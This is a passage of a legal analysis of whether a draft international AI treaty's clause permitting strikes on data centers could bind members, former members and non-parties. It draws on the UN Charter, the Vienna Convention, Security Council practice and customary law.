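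"Enforcement action" generally means coercion that a state could not lawfully use on its own. In 1960 the Organization of American States (OAS) imposed diplomatic and economic sanctions on the Dominican Republic. The Soviet Union asked the UN Security Council to approve them, which would have implied that they needed approval, but the Council only took note of them. Peacekeeping with the host government's consent is also not enforcement action. An AI coalition could therefore restrict chip sales or send invited inspectors without the Council's approval, but it would need that approval to bomb a state that did not consent.

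### Whether silence or later approval is enough

The United States argued in 1962 that the Council could authorize regional action by doing nothing. After finding Soviet missiles in Cuba, President John F. Kennedy announced a naval "quarantine" to stop ships from carrying more weapons there. On 23 October the Organization of American States (OAS) recommended that its members take all necessary measures, including armed force, and the quarantine began the next day. American government lawyers relied mainly on the OAS recommendation rather than on self-defense, since nobody had attacked.

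They argued that the quarantine did not need authorization under Article 53 because the OAS had only recommended it, and so had not taken enforcement action. But the Council also only recommended force in Korea, and if recommendations did not count, any regional body could avoid Article 53 by recommending force instead of ordering it. They also argued that authorization could be implied or come later, and that the Council had given it by discussing a Soviet draft condemning the quarantine without adopting it.

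Treating the Council's silence as authorization reverses the effect of the veto. Under Article 53, a regional body needs the Council's authorization to use force, and any permanent member can block it. If failure to condemn counted as authorization, a permanent member could use force through a regional body, veto the resolution condemning it and then claim the Council's permission. In 1962 the Soviet Union would have vetoed a resolution approving the quarantine and the United States would have vetoed one condemning it, so the Council's silence showed only that the two powers disagreed.

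The quarantine is also a weak precedent because it stopped ships on the high seas, many of them belonging to the Soviet Union, which was not an OAS member. Even if the OAS could approve force against its own members, it would not follow that it could approve force against a non-member.

Kosovo is a stronger case for the argument from silence. In 1998 the Council demanded that Yugoslavia stop attacking civilians there, but Russia and China opposed authorizing force, and NATO began bombing on 24 March 1999 without the Council's authorization. Two days later the Council rejected, by twelve votes to three, a Russian resolution condemning the campaign. In June, after Yugoslavia had accepted a settlement, the Council adopted Resolution 1244, which authorized an international security force in Kosovo.

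The lopsided vote shows that most Council members were unwilling to condemn the bombing, but a defeated draft has no legal effect, so the vote did not authorize it. Resolution 1244 provided for a force to enter after the bombing, with Yugoslavia's agreement, and did not declare the bombing lawful. NATO members could not agree on a justification. According to Johnston, the United States seems to have claimed that NATO needed no authorization, while other members used various arguments, including that the Council had implicitly authorized the campaign. Many states outside NATO condemned the bombing as unlawful, as they had when the United States made a similar claim about Grenada in 1983.

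Approval after the event is more plausible, and the African Union has endorsed it for urgent cases. The Council can support an operation already under way, and its support would make later stages lawful. But a strike on a data center might last one night, leaving no later stages to approve. The attacker would have to act without knowing whether the Council would approve, and a permanent member that would have vetoed the strike beforehand would probably veto approval afterward.

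### What a treaty can do with Article 51

States often use treaties to organize self-defense, and the Charter's drafters added Article 51 partly to protect that practice. Under the 1947 Rio Treaty, for example, an armed attack on one American state counts as an attack on all of them. Johnston points out that the treaty only sets out how its parties will cooperate, and that their right to use force still comes from Article 51. A defense pact can therefore specify who will help and how, but using force under it still requires an armed attack.

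Members under Article XII of the AI drafts similarly recognize that developing superintelligence anywhere would threaten them all. But the Rio Treaty treats an attack on one member as an attack on all only once an attack has happened, while Article XII relies on a threat. Lawyers dispute whether an AI program could itself be an armed attack, and members of an AI treaty cannot settle that question by agreeing among themselves.

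Under Article 31(3)(a) of the Vienna Convention, interpreters must take account of any later agreement "between the parties" about what a treaty means. The parties to the UN Charter are all 193 UN members. If fifty of them announced that the Charter's Article 51 covers large training runs, their announcement would be evidence only of their own views, not an agreement between the parties.

The law of self-defense can change in smaller ways without universal agreement. Johnston argues that Article 51 draws much of its detail from custom, including the requirements of necessity and proportionality and the definition of an armed attack. If state practice changed enough, for instance on attacks by terrorist groups, the meaning of Article 51 would change too. But custom cannot make the words "if an armed attack occurs" cover the mere risk of one. Johnston calls that reading logically and linguistically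 absurd.

To remove the requirement of an armed attack, states would have to change the Charter, custom and the peremptory norm:

| What has to change | Who has to agree |
| --- | --- |
| The Charter, by formal amendment | Two-thirds of UN members (129 of 193), including all five permanent members of the Council |
| Or the Charter, by an agreed new reading | All 193 members |
| Customary law on self-defense | States generally, through practice they accept as law |
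| The peremptory norm on force | A very large majority of states |

Formal amendment would thus need fewer states than reinterpretation. Silence can sometimes count as agreement to a new reading. When the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, Russia took its seat on the Security Council, and other members did not object, although the Charter still names the Soviet Union. But Johnston argues that a change affecting a peremptory norm needs more explicit support. Little such support has appeared so far. In 2014 the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, condemned the doctrine of pre-emptive attack, which Article XII relies on.

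Article 51 also sets conditions that a treaty cannot relax. A state must report its self-defense to the Council immediately, and its right to act lasts only until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. Article XII does not mention reporting to the Council.

### The route through the Security Council

The Council can authorize force even without an attack or a treaty violation. Under Article 39, it must first find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It has interpreted "threat to the peace" broadly enough to include the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa. It could probably apply the term to a project to build superintelligence if enough members believed the danger was real.

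The Council can then order measures short of force under Article 41, such as sanctions, or authorize force under Article 42. It does not have to try sanctions first, but it must judge that they would be inadequate or have proved so. In practice, it uses the phrase "all necessary means", or similar wording, to authorize willing states to use force. That authorization would remove the main legal obstacle in test case 1, because the strike would not need the host government's consent.

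The decision needs nine votes out of fifteen and no vote against from any permanent member (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States). An abstention does not count as a veto. A permanent member that is party to a dispute has to abstain when the Council votes on peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on force. The United States and China could therefore each veto a strike on their own data centers, or on those of an ally. If both led the treaty, the Council would be more likely to authorize force against other countries, since neither would probably veto it. France, Russia and the United Kingdom still could.

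The Council can act quickly when its members agree. It adopted its recommendation on Korea two days after the invasion began. A response at that speed would come in time for the data center in the test cases, which is two weeks from the training limit, but not for a cluster of 100,000 chips, which could reach the same limit within hours.

If a veto blocks the Council, supporters might turn to the General Assembly. In its 1950 "Uniting for Peace" resolution, the Assembly claimed the power to recommend collective measures, including armed force, when the Council fails to act on a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The Assembly can encourage states to use force that is already lawful, such as collective self-defense. Johnston concludes that the Assembly cannot make unlawful force lawful, because governments describe that power as the Council's alone. UN members could extend that power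 to the Assembly only by changing the Charter or collectively agreeing to read it differently.

### Whether the Council could authorize force in advance

The Charter does not require the Council to wait until a state has broken a particular rule. In Resolution 678, adopted on 29 November 1990, the Council authorized states cooperating with Kuwait to use all necessary means unless Iraq complied with earlier Council resolutions by 15 January 1991. Iraq did not withdraw from Kuwait, and the bombing began on 17 January without another Council vote.

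The 1995 Dayton agreement, which ended the war in Bosnia, is a closer model for a treaty. Its military annex required the parties to withdraw and separate their forces. In Resolution 1031, the Council authorized a NATO-led force to take all necessary measures to ensure compliance with the annex. The Council was authorizing force in advance against future breaches of an agreement, and it recorded that the parties had consented. The authorization would expire after about a year unless the Council renewed it.

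Both resolutions dealt with an existing crisis in a known place. An AI treaty would need permission to act against an unknown state, perhaps decades later. The Council might find that uncontrolled development of superintelligence is a threat to the peace wherever it occurs, much as it did in 2004 for the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. But a resolution that let any state bomb any cluster it considered dangerous would give states a decision that the Charter gives to the Council. Scholars disagree about how much control the Council must keep when it authorizes others to use force. A resolution that named the breach, said who had to confirm it and expired after a fixed period would be much easier to defend.

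Permanent members would also hesitate because permission without an end date is hard to take back. Ending it would require another resolution, which any one of them could veto. Russia or China might accept a strike on one kind of project today and be unable to stop American strikes on another kind ten years later.

### Iraq in 1998 and the claim of revived authority

Scher and colleagues cite the 1998 bombing of Iraq as a precedent for Protective Actions. The bombing shows how states can dispute an old authorization. In April 1991, after Iraq's defeat in Kuwait, the Council set ceasefire terms in Resolution 687. Iraq had to give up its chemical, biological and long-range missile programs and accept inspections. The Council did not repeal Resolution 678, and it decided that it would take any further steps needed to implement the terms.

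Iraq obstructed the inspectors repeatedly. In March 1998 the Council warned it of the "severest consequences" if it broke a new agreement on access. Iraq then stopped cooperating, and in November the Council condemned this as a "flagrant violation" of Resolution 687. The United States and Britain struck Iraq with aircraft and missiles from 16 to 19 December. Both governments argued that Iraq's breach had undone the ceasefire and so revived the 1990 permission to use force.

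The argument had some support. American, British and French aircraft bombed Iraqi targets in January 1993, after the Council's president warned Iraq about similar breaches. The UN secretary-general, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, said the raid had a mandate under Resolution 678. The Council had also declared in 1998 that Iraq was in breach, so the United States and Britain were not relying only on their own judgment of the facts.

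The other side had the better reading of the texts. Resolution 678 authorized force mainly to free Kuwait, which the coalition had done seven years earlier. Resolution 687 left further steps to the Council, not to individual members. When the Council issued its warning in March 1998, several members, including Russia, China and France, insisted that the warning gave no state an automatic right to attack. Russia and China condemned the December strikes. The United States and Britain used much the same argument for their 2003 invasion of Iraq, and even fewer governments accepted it.

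Even if the American and British argument was correct, the bombing would be a poor precedent for Article XII, because the claimed permission came from a Council resolution rather than a disarmament treaty. An AI treaty would have no earlier resolution to revive. The episode has also made other governments more careful. When the Council imposed sanctions on Iran's nuclear program in December 2006, it acted under Article 41, which excludes force, and stated that any additional measures would need further decisions.

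### How existing treaties refer violations to the Council

Arms control treaties usually refer serious violations to the UN Security Council rather than authorize force themselves. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has had such a procedure since its founding. Under Article XII of its Statute, inspectors report a violation to the director general, who passes the report to the agency's 35-state Board of Governors. The Board calls on the state to correct the problem and reports the violation to the Security Council, the General Assembly and all IAEA members. If the state does not comply within a reasonable time, the Board can cut off assistance, ask for the return of nuclear material and suspend the state's membership privileges.

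This procedure establishes the facts and brings them to the Council's attention, but it can be slow. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and reported it to the Council in February 2006, ten months before the first sanctions. A finding also does not permit anyone to use force. The Board again found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025, the day before Israel attacked, and the United States justified its own strikes later that month as self-defense.

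Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, particularly grave cases also go to the General Assembly and the Security Council, and the convention's Executive Council can refer urgent ones directly. Scher and colleagues say that their own Executive Council's recommendations "may be similarly escalated", but a member can attack without waiting for the Security Council to respond.

A permanent member of the Security Council can veto enforcement against a violator it protects, as happened with Syria. In September 2013, after a nerve gas attack near Damascus, the Council ordered Syria to destroy its chemical weapons and decided that it would impose measures under Chapter VII if Syria failed to comply, but imposing them still required another vote. Investigators later found that Syrian forces had used chlorine as a weapon, and in February 2017 Russia and China vetoed a draft resolution that would have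 imposed sanctions. In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian chemical weapons sites without the Council's authorization. Britain's published legal justification was humanitarian intervention, not the Chemical Weapons Convention.

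## Checking whether the clause can reach states that never joined or have left

If the Security Council will not act, supporters of Article XII of the AI drafts can rely only on the treaty. But the governments they worry about most may never join it, or may leave when its limits become inconvenient.

### What it takes to bind an outsider

Article 34 of the Vienna Convention applies the *pacta tertiis* rule to both rights and duties. Under Article 35, a non-party takes on a duty only if the parties meant the provision to create one and the non-party "expressly accepts that obligation in writing" (FCDO, 1980), so neither silence nor a habit of following the treaty is enough. Rights are easier to give because a state can always decline them, so Article 36 presumes that a non-party agrees unless it indicates otherwise.

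The commentary in the International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966) traces this rule to a Roman maxim about contracts but bases it on the sovereignty and independence of states. The Commission's members disagreed about whether a treaty can give an outside state rights before that state accepts them, but all agreed that a treaty cannot impose duties on an outside state without its consent. *Treaties and Third States* (1975), a law journal article, describes the Convention's rules as a victory for a rigid view of consent over more flexible ones.

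The older cases are just as firm. In the 1920s the United States and the Netherlands arbitrated a dispute over Palmas, a small island south of the Philippines. The United States claimed the island through Spain, which had ceded the Philippines in 1898. The arbitrator, Max Huber, held in 1928 that treaties in which other countries recognized Spain's sovereignty over the Philippines could not bind the Netherlands, and that no treaty could dispose of "the rights of independent third Powers".

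In the Free Zones case of 1932, the Permanent Court of International Justice ruled on a state that had accepted only part of a treaty it had not joined. Older agreements had kept certain French districts near Geneva outside France's customs border, and France argued that Article 435 of the Treaty of Versailles had abolished these zones. Switzerland was not a party to the treaty, but in a note of May 1919 it had accepted the article on conditions, one of which was that it did not agree to give up the zones. The court held that Article 435 bound Switzerland only as far as the note accepted it. Similarly, a government outside an AI treaty that promised in writing to respect the limits on training would be bound by those limits, but it would not have accepted Article XII.

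### Why members cannot license one another

Treaty members cannot permit one another to bomb an outsider's territory, even if Article XII imposes no duty on outsiders and only gives members permission to act. A state can give permission only for what it controls. Canada can let American aircraft bomb a site in Canada, but not one in Brazil. Fifty states acting together could not permit the strike in Brazil either, because each has authority only over its own territory. The International Law Commission also reads the cases as covering rights as well as duties, so a treaty cannot modify an outsider's legal rights, including its right not to be bombed, without its consent.

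Under Article 30(4)(b) of the Vienna Convention, when two states share one treaty but not another on the same subject, the treaty they share governs their relations. A member of the AI treaty and a country that stayed out would nearly always both be parties to the UN Charter, so the Charter would govern any strike between them.

Article XII would still have some effect among the members, who promise not to punish one another for Protective Actions. Article I also requires them to assist, or at least not impede, "reasonable measures" to stop development in countries outside the treaty. A member could meet that duty by sharing intelligence or joining an export ban, but if it lent its airfields for an unlawful strike, it could share responsibility for the strike. If it had a defense pact with the target, the target could still demand help under the pact, because the target never agreed to give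 up that right.

### Claimed exceptions

Article 2(6) of the UN Charter would not help an AI coalition bind states outside its treaty, though it looks like a precedent. It requires the UN to ensure that non-members act in accordance with the Charter's principles as far as necessary for peace and security. The jurist Hans Kelsen thought it imposed duties on non-members. A more cautious reading is that it gives the UN a task, and that customary international law is why non-members must refrain from force. Even on Kelsen's reading, the article empowers the UN rather than a group of its members, and the principles it extends to non-members include the ban on force.

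Article 75 of the Vienna Convention makes an exception for aggressor states. Some governments had asked about terms imposed on a country that starts a war, and the International Law Commission agreed that these do not require that country's consent if the measures taken against it comply with the UN Charter. An AI treaty could use this exception only against a state that had already committed aggression, and training a model is not aggression under any accepted definition.

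The more difficult exception concerns treaties that are said to create a status valid for everyone, which lawyers call objective regimes. Three kinds of territory supply the usual examples:

- **Demilitarized islands.** In 1856 Britain, France and Russia agreed that nobody would fortify the Åland Islands in the Baltic, which were then Russian. In 1920 a committee of jurists advised the League of Nations that Sweden could insist on this although it was not a party, and that any state holding the islands had to comply.
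- **Canals.** The Treaty of Versailles opened Germany's Kiel Canal to ships of all nations at peace with Germany, including nations that had not signed the treaty.
- **Antarctica.** Twelve states signed the 1959 Antarctic Treaty, which reserves a whole continent for peaceful purposes.

Some members of the International Law Commission wanted a separate article on such treaties. Others thought the ordinary rules already explained them, since non-parties can accept rights under a treaty and custom can later extend its duties to them. At the Commission's *855th meeting* (1966), one member argued that the duty to keep treaties had never been understood to confer rights and obligations on non-parties. The Commission left the article out because it doubted that states would generally accept it.

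Even if objective regimes exist, an AI treaty does not resemble these examples. Russia owned the Åland Islands and agreed to the restriction, so the restriction passed to Finland with the territory. Germany was a party to the treaty that opened its canal, and outsiders gained a right of passage rather than a duty. Antarctica is the best comparison, because the treaty's members want to control what outsiders do there. But no part of Antarctica is undisputed national territory, and in Article X the members promise only "appropriate efforts, consistent with the Charter" to keep others from violating the treaty's principles. The AI drafts would regulate what a government does inside its own borders and would use military force to enforce the rule.

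Many treaties deny benefits to outsiders without legally binding them. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, requires its parties to ban trade in the chemicals it controls with states outside it, unless those states can show that they meet its limits. The ban puts heavy pressure on outsiders to comply, but it places them under no legal duty because each party is restricting only its own trade.

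### Which parts of the AI drafts need an outsider's consent

Many of the measures the AI drafts direct at outsiders are of this second type, and members could take them without anyone's permission. The draft published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* sets a "presumption of denial" for selling AI chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside the treaty, and restricts sales of other advanced chips to them.

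| Provision | Does it need the outsider's consent? |
| --- | --- |
| Refusing to sell chips and chipmaking equipment | No, though trade treaties may limit it |
| Visa bans and most trade sanctions | No, with the same limit |
| Offering asylum to whistleblowers | No |
| Watching sites by satellite | No |
| Inspecting a suspected site within 24 hours | Yes |
| Limiting the outsider's own training runs | Yes |
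| Seizing, sabotaging or bombing a data center | Yes, unless self-defense or the Security Council's authorization applies |

The inspection provision requires "the nation in which the site is present" to grant access, without saying that the nation must be a member. While they wait, officials may also search people and vehicles leaving the site. On a non-member's territory, both the access and the searches would need that government's permission.

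Article I's statement that outsiders "are denied such access" to certain AI chips can be read in two ways. If it means that members will not supply the chips, it is a lawful policy. If it means that an outsider may not own chips it has made or already bought, the members are claiming a power over outsiders that they do not have.

A refusal to sell chips could still breach a different treaty. If the outsider belongs to the World Trade Organization (WTO), the AI treaty's members would have to justify the refusal under WTO rules, probably by invoking the exception for essential security interests. Alternatively, they could sell it chips on the condition that it accepts monitoring. Under Article 36(2) of the Vienna Convention, an outsider that exercises a right under a treaty must comply with the conditions attached to that right. Accepting monitored chips would not count as agreeing to airstrikes,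 because an agreement to airstrikes would have to be express and in writing.

### Whether consent can outlive membership

A state that has left the treaty differs from one that never joined because it once agreed to Article XII. Article 54 of the Vienna Convention lets a state withdraw as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. Under Article 70, the state no longer has to perform the treaty once its withdrawal takes effect, "unless the treaty otherwise provides or the parties otherwise agree". A departing state therefore remains a full member during the AI drafts' twelve-month notice period.

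The argument that Article XV(4) keeps a former member exposed to attack starts from those opening words of Article 70. The AI drafts do provide otherwise, since under them a state that has withdrawn "remains subject to Protective Actions". The International Law Commission wrote that such conditions, whether in the treaty or agreed on departure, "must prevail". Its example was a 1962 convention on nuclear-powered ships, under which liability for accidents continues for a time after the convention ends. An attacker could add that ratifying Article XV(4) is the express written acceptance that Article 35 requires of an outsider, and that under Article 37 an outsider normally cannot cancel such a duty without the parties' agreement. There is also the practical argument that if leaving ended all exposure, a state could wait out the twelve months and then build what the treaty forbids.

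The first argument against applying the clause to former members is that Article XV(4) does not contain a departing state's agreement to future strikes on its territory. It provides that nothing in the withdrawal article limits Article XII, and it calls the former member a "non-Party". It therefore relies on Article XII's claim to cover outsiders in general, which fails for the reasons already given. Scher and colleagues explain that a departing state forgoes its right to AI infrastructure "in the eyes of all parties", but that phrase describes the view of the states that remain.

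The Commission's examples are also much milder than Article XV(4). Besides the convention on nuclear ships, it cited the European Convention on Human Rights, under which a state that leaves remains responsible for what it did as a member. Both treaties preserve legal responsibility for matters connected with the period when they applied. Article XV(4) would permit military action, with no time limit, over conduct that begins after a state has left.

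Even a well-drafted exit condition would leave the main problem of whether a former member still consents to force on its territory. Article 70 determines which treaty duties survive withdrawal, but the law on the use of force governs that consent. If a member's objection ends its consent, as most specialists think, formal withdrawal must end it too, since it is hard to imagine a clearer objection. The argument against Article XV(4) is therefore stronger, although an exit condition requiring a former member to accept inspections for some years could well be valid.

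Scher and colleagues also mention penalties for withdrawal that would not require airstrikes. States could keep important AI hardware in other countries, which could confiscate it if the owner withdrew. The host would be acting on its own territory, so Article 2(4) would not prohibit the confiscation. They also suggest "killswitches" that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's chips. Using a killswitch against a country that had left the treaty and objected would be harder to defend, because it would disable equipment on that country's soil.

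### North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Scher and colleagues cite the UN sanctions on North Korea to support their claim that a former member can remain subject to Protective Actions. North Korea joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1985 and concluded an agreement on inspections in 1992, according to *DPRK Announces NPT Withdrawal* by the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation. The head of the International Atomic Energy Agency later said in the agency's *Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* that the country had been in "chronic non-compliance" since 1993, when inspectors could not verify that it had declared all its nuclear material.

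North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in March 1993, then suspended it in June, a day before the treaty's three-month notice period ran out. It announced its withdrawal again on 10 January 2003. *Text of North Korea’s Statement on NPT Withdrawal* (2003), published by the state news agency KCNA, blamed American hostility for threatening the country's "supreme interests". The draft AI treaties use the same phrase in their withdrawal clause.

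North Korea said that it had left the NPT immediately. In February, KCNA (2003) explained that the government had merely lifted its moratorium on the earlier withdrawal. Other governments disputed this, since the treaty does not provide for pausing a notice and restarting it ten years later. The dispute mattered less after April 2003, when a new three-month notice would also have expired, although some states have never accepted the withdrawal as valid. The International Atomic Energy Agency's board referred the matter to the Security Council on 12 February 2003, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group. The Council adopted no resolution on North Korea until July 2006, after the country had tested missiles.

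North Korea tested a nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006, and the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1718 five days later. The Council's voting record, *Security Council resolution 1718 (2006)*, shows fifteen votes in favor and none against. The resolution banned trade in major weapons and luxury goods, froze assets and restricted travel. It demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and ordered it to give up its nuclear weapons and meet the obligations of NPT parties.

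That last order is the best evidence for Scher and colleagues, because it shows that leaving a treaty does not always free a state from the treaty's rules. But the order got its force from the UN Charter, which had bound North Korea since it joined the UN in 1991. ASIL's *Security Council Resolution 1718 on North Korea's Nuclear Test* explains that the Council found a threat to international peace, and that Chapter VII lets it respond with binding measures. The Council could have given the same order to a country that had never joined the NPT, so the sanctions' lawfulness did not depend on North Korea's former NPT membership.

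The sanctions in Resolution 1718 also did not include force, so no government could have cited the resolution as permission to bomb a North Korean reactor. The Council acted under Article 41 of the Charter and stated that any additional measures would need further decisions, as it did with Iran two months later. It also used Article 41 for later rounds of sanctions on North Korea, up to 2017.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the sanctions did not stop North Korea's weapons program. That failure may be a good policy argument for a stronger deterrent, but the case offers no legal precedent for one.

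### Test case 2: the former member that kept its chips

In test case 2, the host state left the treaty but kept the chips it should have surrendered or disabled, and it is now close to the training limit. A member cannot lawfully bomb the data center on the basis of Article XV(4), because the host state's consent ended when it left.

The attacker might argue that the withdrawal never took effect, because the state kept its chips. The AI drafts do not clearly make disposing of chips a condition of leaving. Even if a court accepted the argument, the state would still be a member that objects to the strike, as in test case 1, where the best-supported answer is also that the strike is unlawful.

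While it was still a party, the former member broke its duty to dispose of the chips, and it remains responsible for that breach after leaving. The other members can demand that it surrender the chips now. They can also take peaceful countermeasures, such as suspending duties they owe it under other agreements. But they cannot treat the new training run as a breach of the treaty's limits, because those limits no longer bind the former member.

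### Test case 3: the state that never joined

The answer is even clearer for the state in test case 3, which has always refused to accept the treaty's limits. It has no duty under the treaty to stop its training run, and it has never agreed to a strike. Article XII gives the attacker no legal basis for one, however many states have ratified the treaty. Bombing the data center would breach Article 2(4) of the Charter unless the attacker could show self-defense.

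The members also have fewer peaceful options than in test case 2. Countermeasures are lawful only in response to a breach, and this state has not broken any promise to the members. Unless customary international law or some other rule forbids the training run, the members can take only steps that would be lawful anyway, such as refusing to sell chips, denying visas or cutting off aid.

If a member attacked a state that never joined or has left, that state could defend itself under Article 51 of the UN Charter and ask its allies to help, because only members promise not to respond with force.

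## Checking whether a holdout could be bound by custom instead

Custom can bind a state to an AI treaty's rule even if the state never joins the treaty. Under Article 38 of the Vienna Convention, the *pacta tertiis* rule does not stop a treaty rule from binding a non-party once states recognize it as customary law. If states generally came to accept that nobody may build superintelligence, the non-party in test case 3 would break the law by building it.

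### How a treaty rule becomes custom

The International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018) explain how a treaty can contribute to custom. It may record an existing customary rule, complete one that is starting to form, or lead states into a practice that they later accept as law. No customary rule limits AI training, so an AI treaty would have to help create one.

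The International Court of Justice made it hard to bind a holdout through custom in *North Sea Continental Shelf* (1969). Denmark and the Netherlands wanted to fix their seabed boundaries with West Germany by equidistance, which gives each point to the state with the nearest coast. That would have left West Germany a small share because its coast curves inward. A 1958 convention contained the rule, but West Germany had signed the convention without ratifying it. The court held that equidistance had not become custom. It asked whether the rule was of a kind that could serve as general law, whether practice had been extensive and virtually uniform, and whether states had acted from a sense of legal duty. Denmark and the Netherlands cited about fifteen boundaries, but over half the states concerned were or soon became parties to the convention, so those states were presumably just applying it.

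Members of an AI treaty who limited their training runs would be keeping a promise to one another, which is weak evidence of custom. The International Law Commission gives more weight to how members deal with non-parties and how non-parties behave among themselves. In 1970 the American jurist Richard Baxter pointed out that as more states join a treaty, fewer remain outside it to show that its rules have become custom.

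Restraint by outsiders would also be hard to interpret. Most governments could not train a frontier model even if they wanted to, so their failure to train one does not show that they think the law forbids it. The Commission looks for practice by states that had an opportunity to apply the rule. It sets no minimum period for a custom to form, but it rejects "instant custom". If superintelligence is only a few years away, a customary ban might form too late to matter.

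The training limit in the AI drafts is unlikely to become customary law, because it can change at once and a state outside the treaty could hardly be expected to follow each change. A numerical limit can become custom, as the twelve-mile limit for territorial seas did, but a general ban on building superintelligence could more plausibly do so than the drafts' limit. Even under such a ban, the treaty's presumption about large training runs would not apply to the holdout in test case 3, so the members would have to prove what it was building.

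### Why the United States and China would weigh heavily

In the North Sea case, the ICJ said that very widespread participation in a treaty might be enough to create custom, even if little time had passed, as long as the participants included the "specially affected" states. The International Law Commission describes these as the states most involved in an activity or most likely to be concerned with the rule. For example, identifying a customary rule on navigation requires looking at coastal states and the states where ships are registered. The Commission adds that the term does not refer to a state's power.

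For a ban on superintelligence, the United States and China are the obvious specially affected states because their companies train most of the leading models. Chip production alone would understate China's position. Mahmood (2026), in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, estimates China's own output of AI computing power at about 4% of the American level, but says China gets most of its computing power from smuggled American chips and remote access to others. Countries that host large foreign data centers or make chipmaking equipment, such as the Netherlands, could also claim to be specially affected.

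Fifty or even a hundred states without frontier AI would probably not create a customary ban while the United States or China openly rejected it. A supporter of the ban could argue that superintelligence threatens everybody, so every state is specially affected and those two deserve no extra weight. The ICJ's 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons suggests that this argument would not be enough. A nuclear war would also harm states that have no nuclear weapons, and the General Assembly had passed many resolutions against using them. The court still found that no customary ban had emerged, partly because a number of states adhered strongly to deterrence.

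### How a state can exempt itself

A state that opposes a customary rule while it is forming may be exempt from it as a persistent objector. Two ICJ judgments are usually cited for this. In the *Asylum* case (1950), Colombia had sheltered a Peruvian opposition leader, Víctor Raúl Haya de la Torre, in its embassy in Lima. It claimed that Latin American custom let it decide by itself that his offense was political, which would have entitled him to asylum. The court found no such custom, and added that it would not have bound Peru anyway, because Peru had repudiated it by not ratifying the relevant treaties. In the *Fisheries* case (1951), Britain argued that a country could not draw a closing line longer than ten miles across a bay. The court held that this was not a general rule, and that it would not apply to Norway anyway, because Norway had always opposed its use on the Norwegian coast.

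Conclusion 15 of the International Law Commission's 2018 work sets strict conditions for the exemption:

- **Timing.** The state must object before the rule has formed. An objection made afterward is too late.
- **Clarity.** The state must reject the rule unambiguously and make its position known to other governments. A written or spoken statement is enough.
- **Persistence.** The state must repeat the objection when silence would suggest that it had given in, and must avoid significant contradictions. If it drops the objection, the rule binds it.

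The objecting state has to prove that it meets these conditions. The state in test case 3 has consistently refused the treaty's limits, but declining to join a treaty is not clearly the same as rejecting a customary rule. In the *Asylum* case the ICJ accepted Peru's failure to ratify as repudiation, while the Commission's test seems to require more. The five permanent members of the Security Council, all nuclear powers, showed how to meet that test in 2018, when they declared that the treaty banning nuclear weapons would not bind them and that they rejected any claim that it contributed to customary law.

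Some scholars doubt that the exemption exists. The ICJ did not need its remarks on the exemption to decide either case, since it had already found that the claimed custom did not exist. In 1985 Ted Stein found hardly any instances of a state claiming or receiving the exemption, and Jonathan Charney argued that objectors usually give way in the end. Several maritime states, for example, opposed the twelve-mile territorial sea and later accepted it. The International Law Commission acknowledges "differing views" but replies that the difficulty of keeping up an objection does not disprove the exemption. It also points to governments that rely on the exemption, including the United States, whose Defense Department recognizes it in its law of war manual.

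The dispute partly reflects disagreement about why custom binds states. If it binds them because they have tacitly consented, a state that openly refused should be exempt. Another view is that custom binds states because they need common rules, so it makes little sense to exempt one of them, especially from a ban on something that could kill people everywhere. Governments' support for the exemption makes a court more likely to accept it, but a holdout would be unwise to depend on it.

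### Why an objection would fail against a peremptory ban

Conclusion 14 of the International Law Commission's 2022 work on peremptory norms rules out the persistent objector exemption for such norms. The rapporteur's reason, given in an earlier draft (International Law Commission, 2018), was that peremptory norms bind everyone. If a ban on superintelligence became peremptory, even a state that had objected from the start would have to obey it.

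A ban would need very broad acceptance to become peremptory, like any other such norm. According to a United Nations summary of a debate among governments, Britain argued that persistent objections to a customary rule while it is forming help to show whether states have accepted it as peremptory. Cyprus emphasized that the exemption for persistent objectors should not apply once a norm is peremptory. These positions are compatible, because American or Chinese opposition could prevent a ban from becoming peremptory but could not exempt either country if it did.

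The draft AI treaties would be mixed evidence that the ban is peremptory. They describe a threat to all humanity, but they let states withdraw on twelve months' notice, which suggests that states may opt out of the ban. The withdrawal clauses aren't conclusive, since states can also withdraw from the Genocide Convention, and the prohibition of genocide is undoubtedly peremptory.

### How far any AI norm has come

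By December 2026 states had no customary rule against building superintelligence, and they had barely begun to form one. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus its first general resolution on AI, proposed by the United States. It encouraged "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems but set no limit on what anyone could build. In August 2025 the Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, neither of which can make binding rules. Assembly resolutions can be evidence of what states accept as law, but these resolutions contain no ban.

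On 23 November 2026, UN secretary-general António Guterres called for a multilateral framework within a year to manage AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He suggested starting with agreement on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). A secretary-general's proposal is not state practice, and governments could adopt everything he proposed without prohibiting any kind of AI.

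Two weeks earlier, six countries and ten companies had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The countries were France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). The American treasury secretary took part in the talks, but neither the United States nor China signed. The official text commits the signatories to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks (Élysée, *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, 2026). The Dutch government calls the text a "diplomatic statement" (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). The companies' signatures do not count toward custom, because only the practice of states and some international organizations can create it.

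On 29 September, American companies also signed an accord at the White House that provides for internal safety controls and outside audits. Mahmood notes that it does not legally bind them.

### Whether American opposition counts as persistent objection

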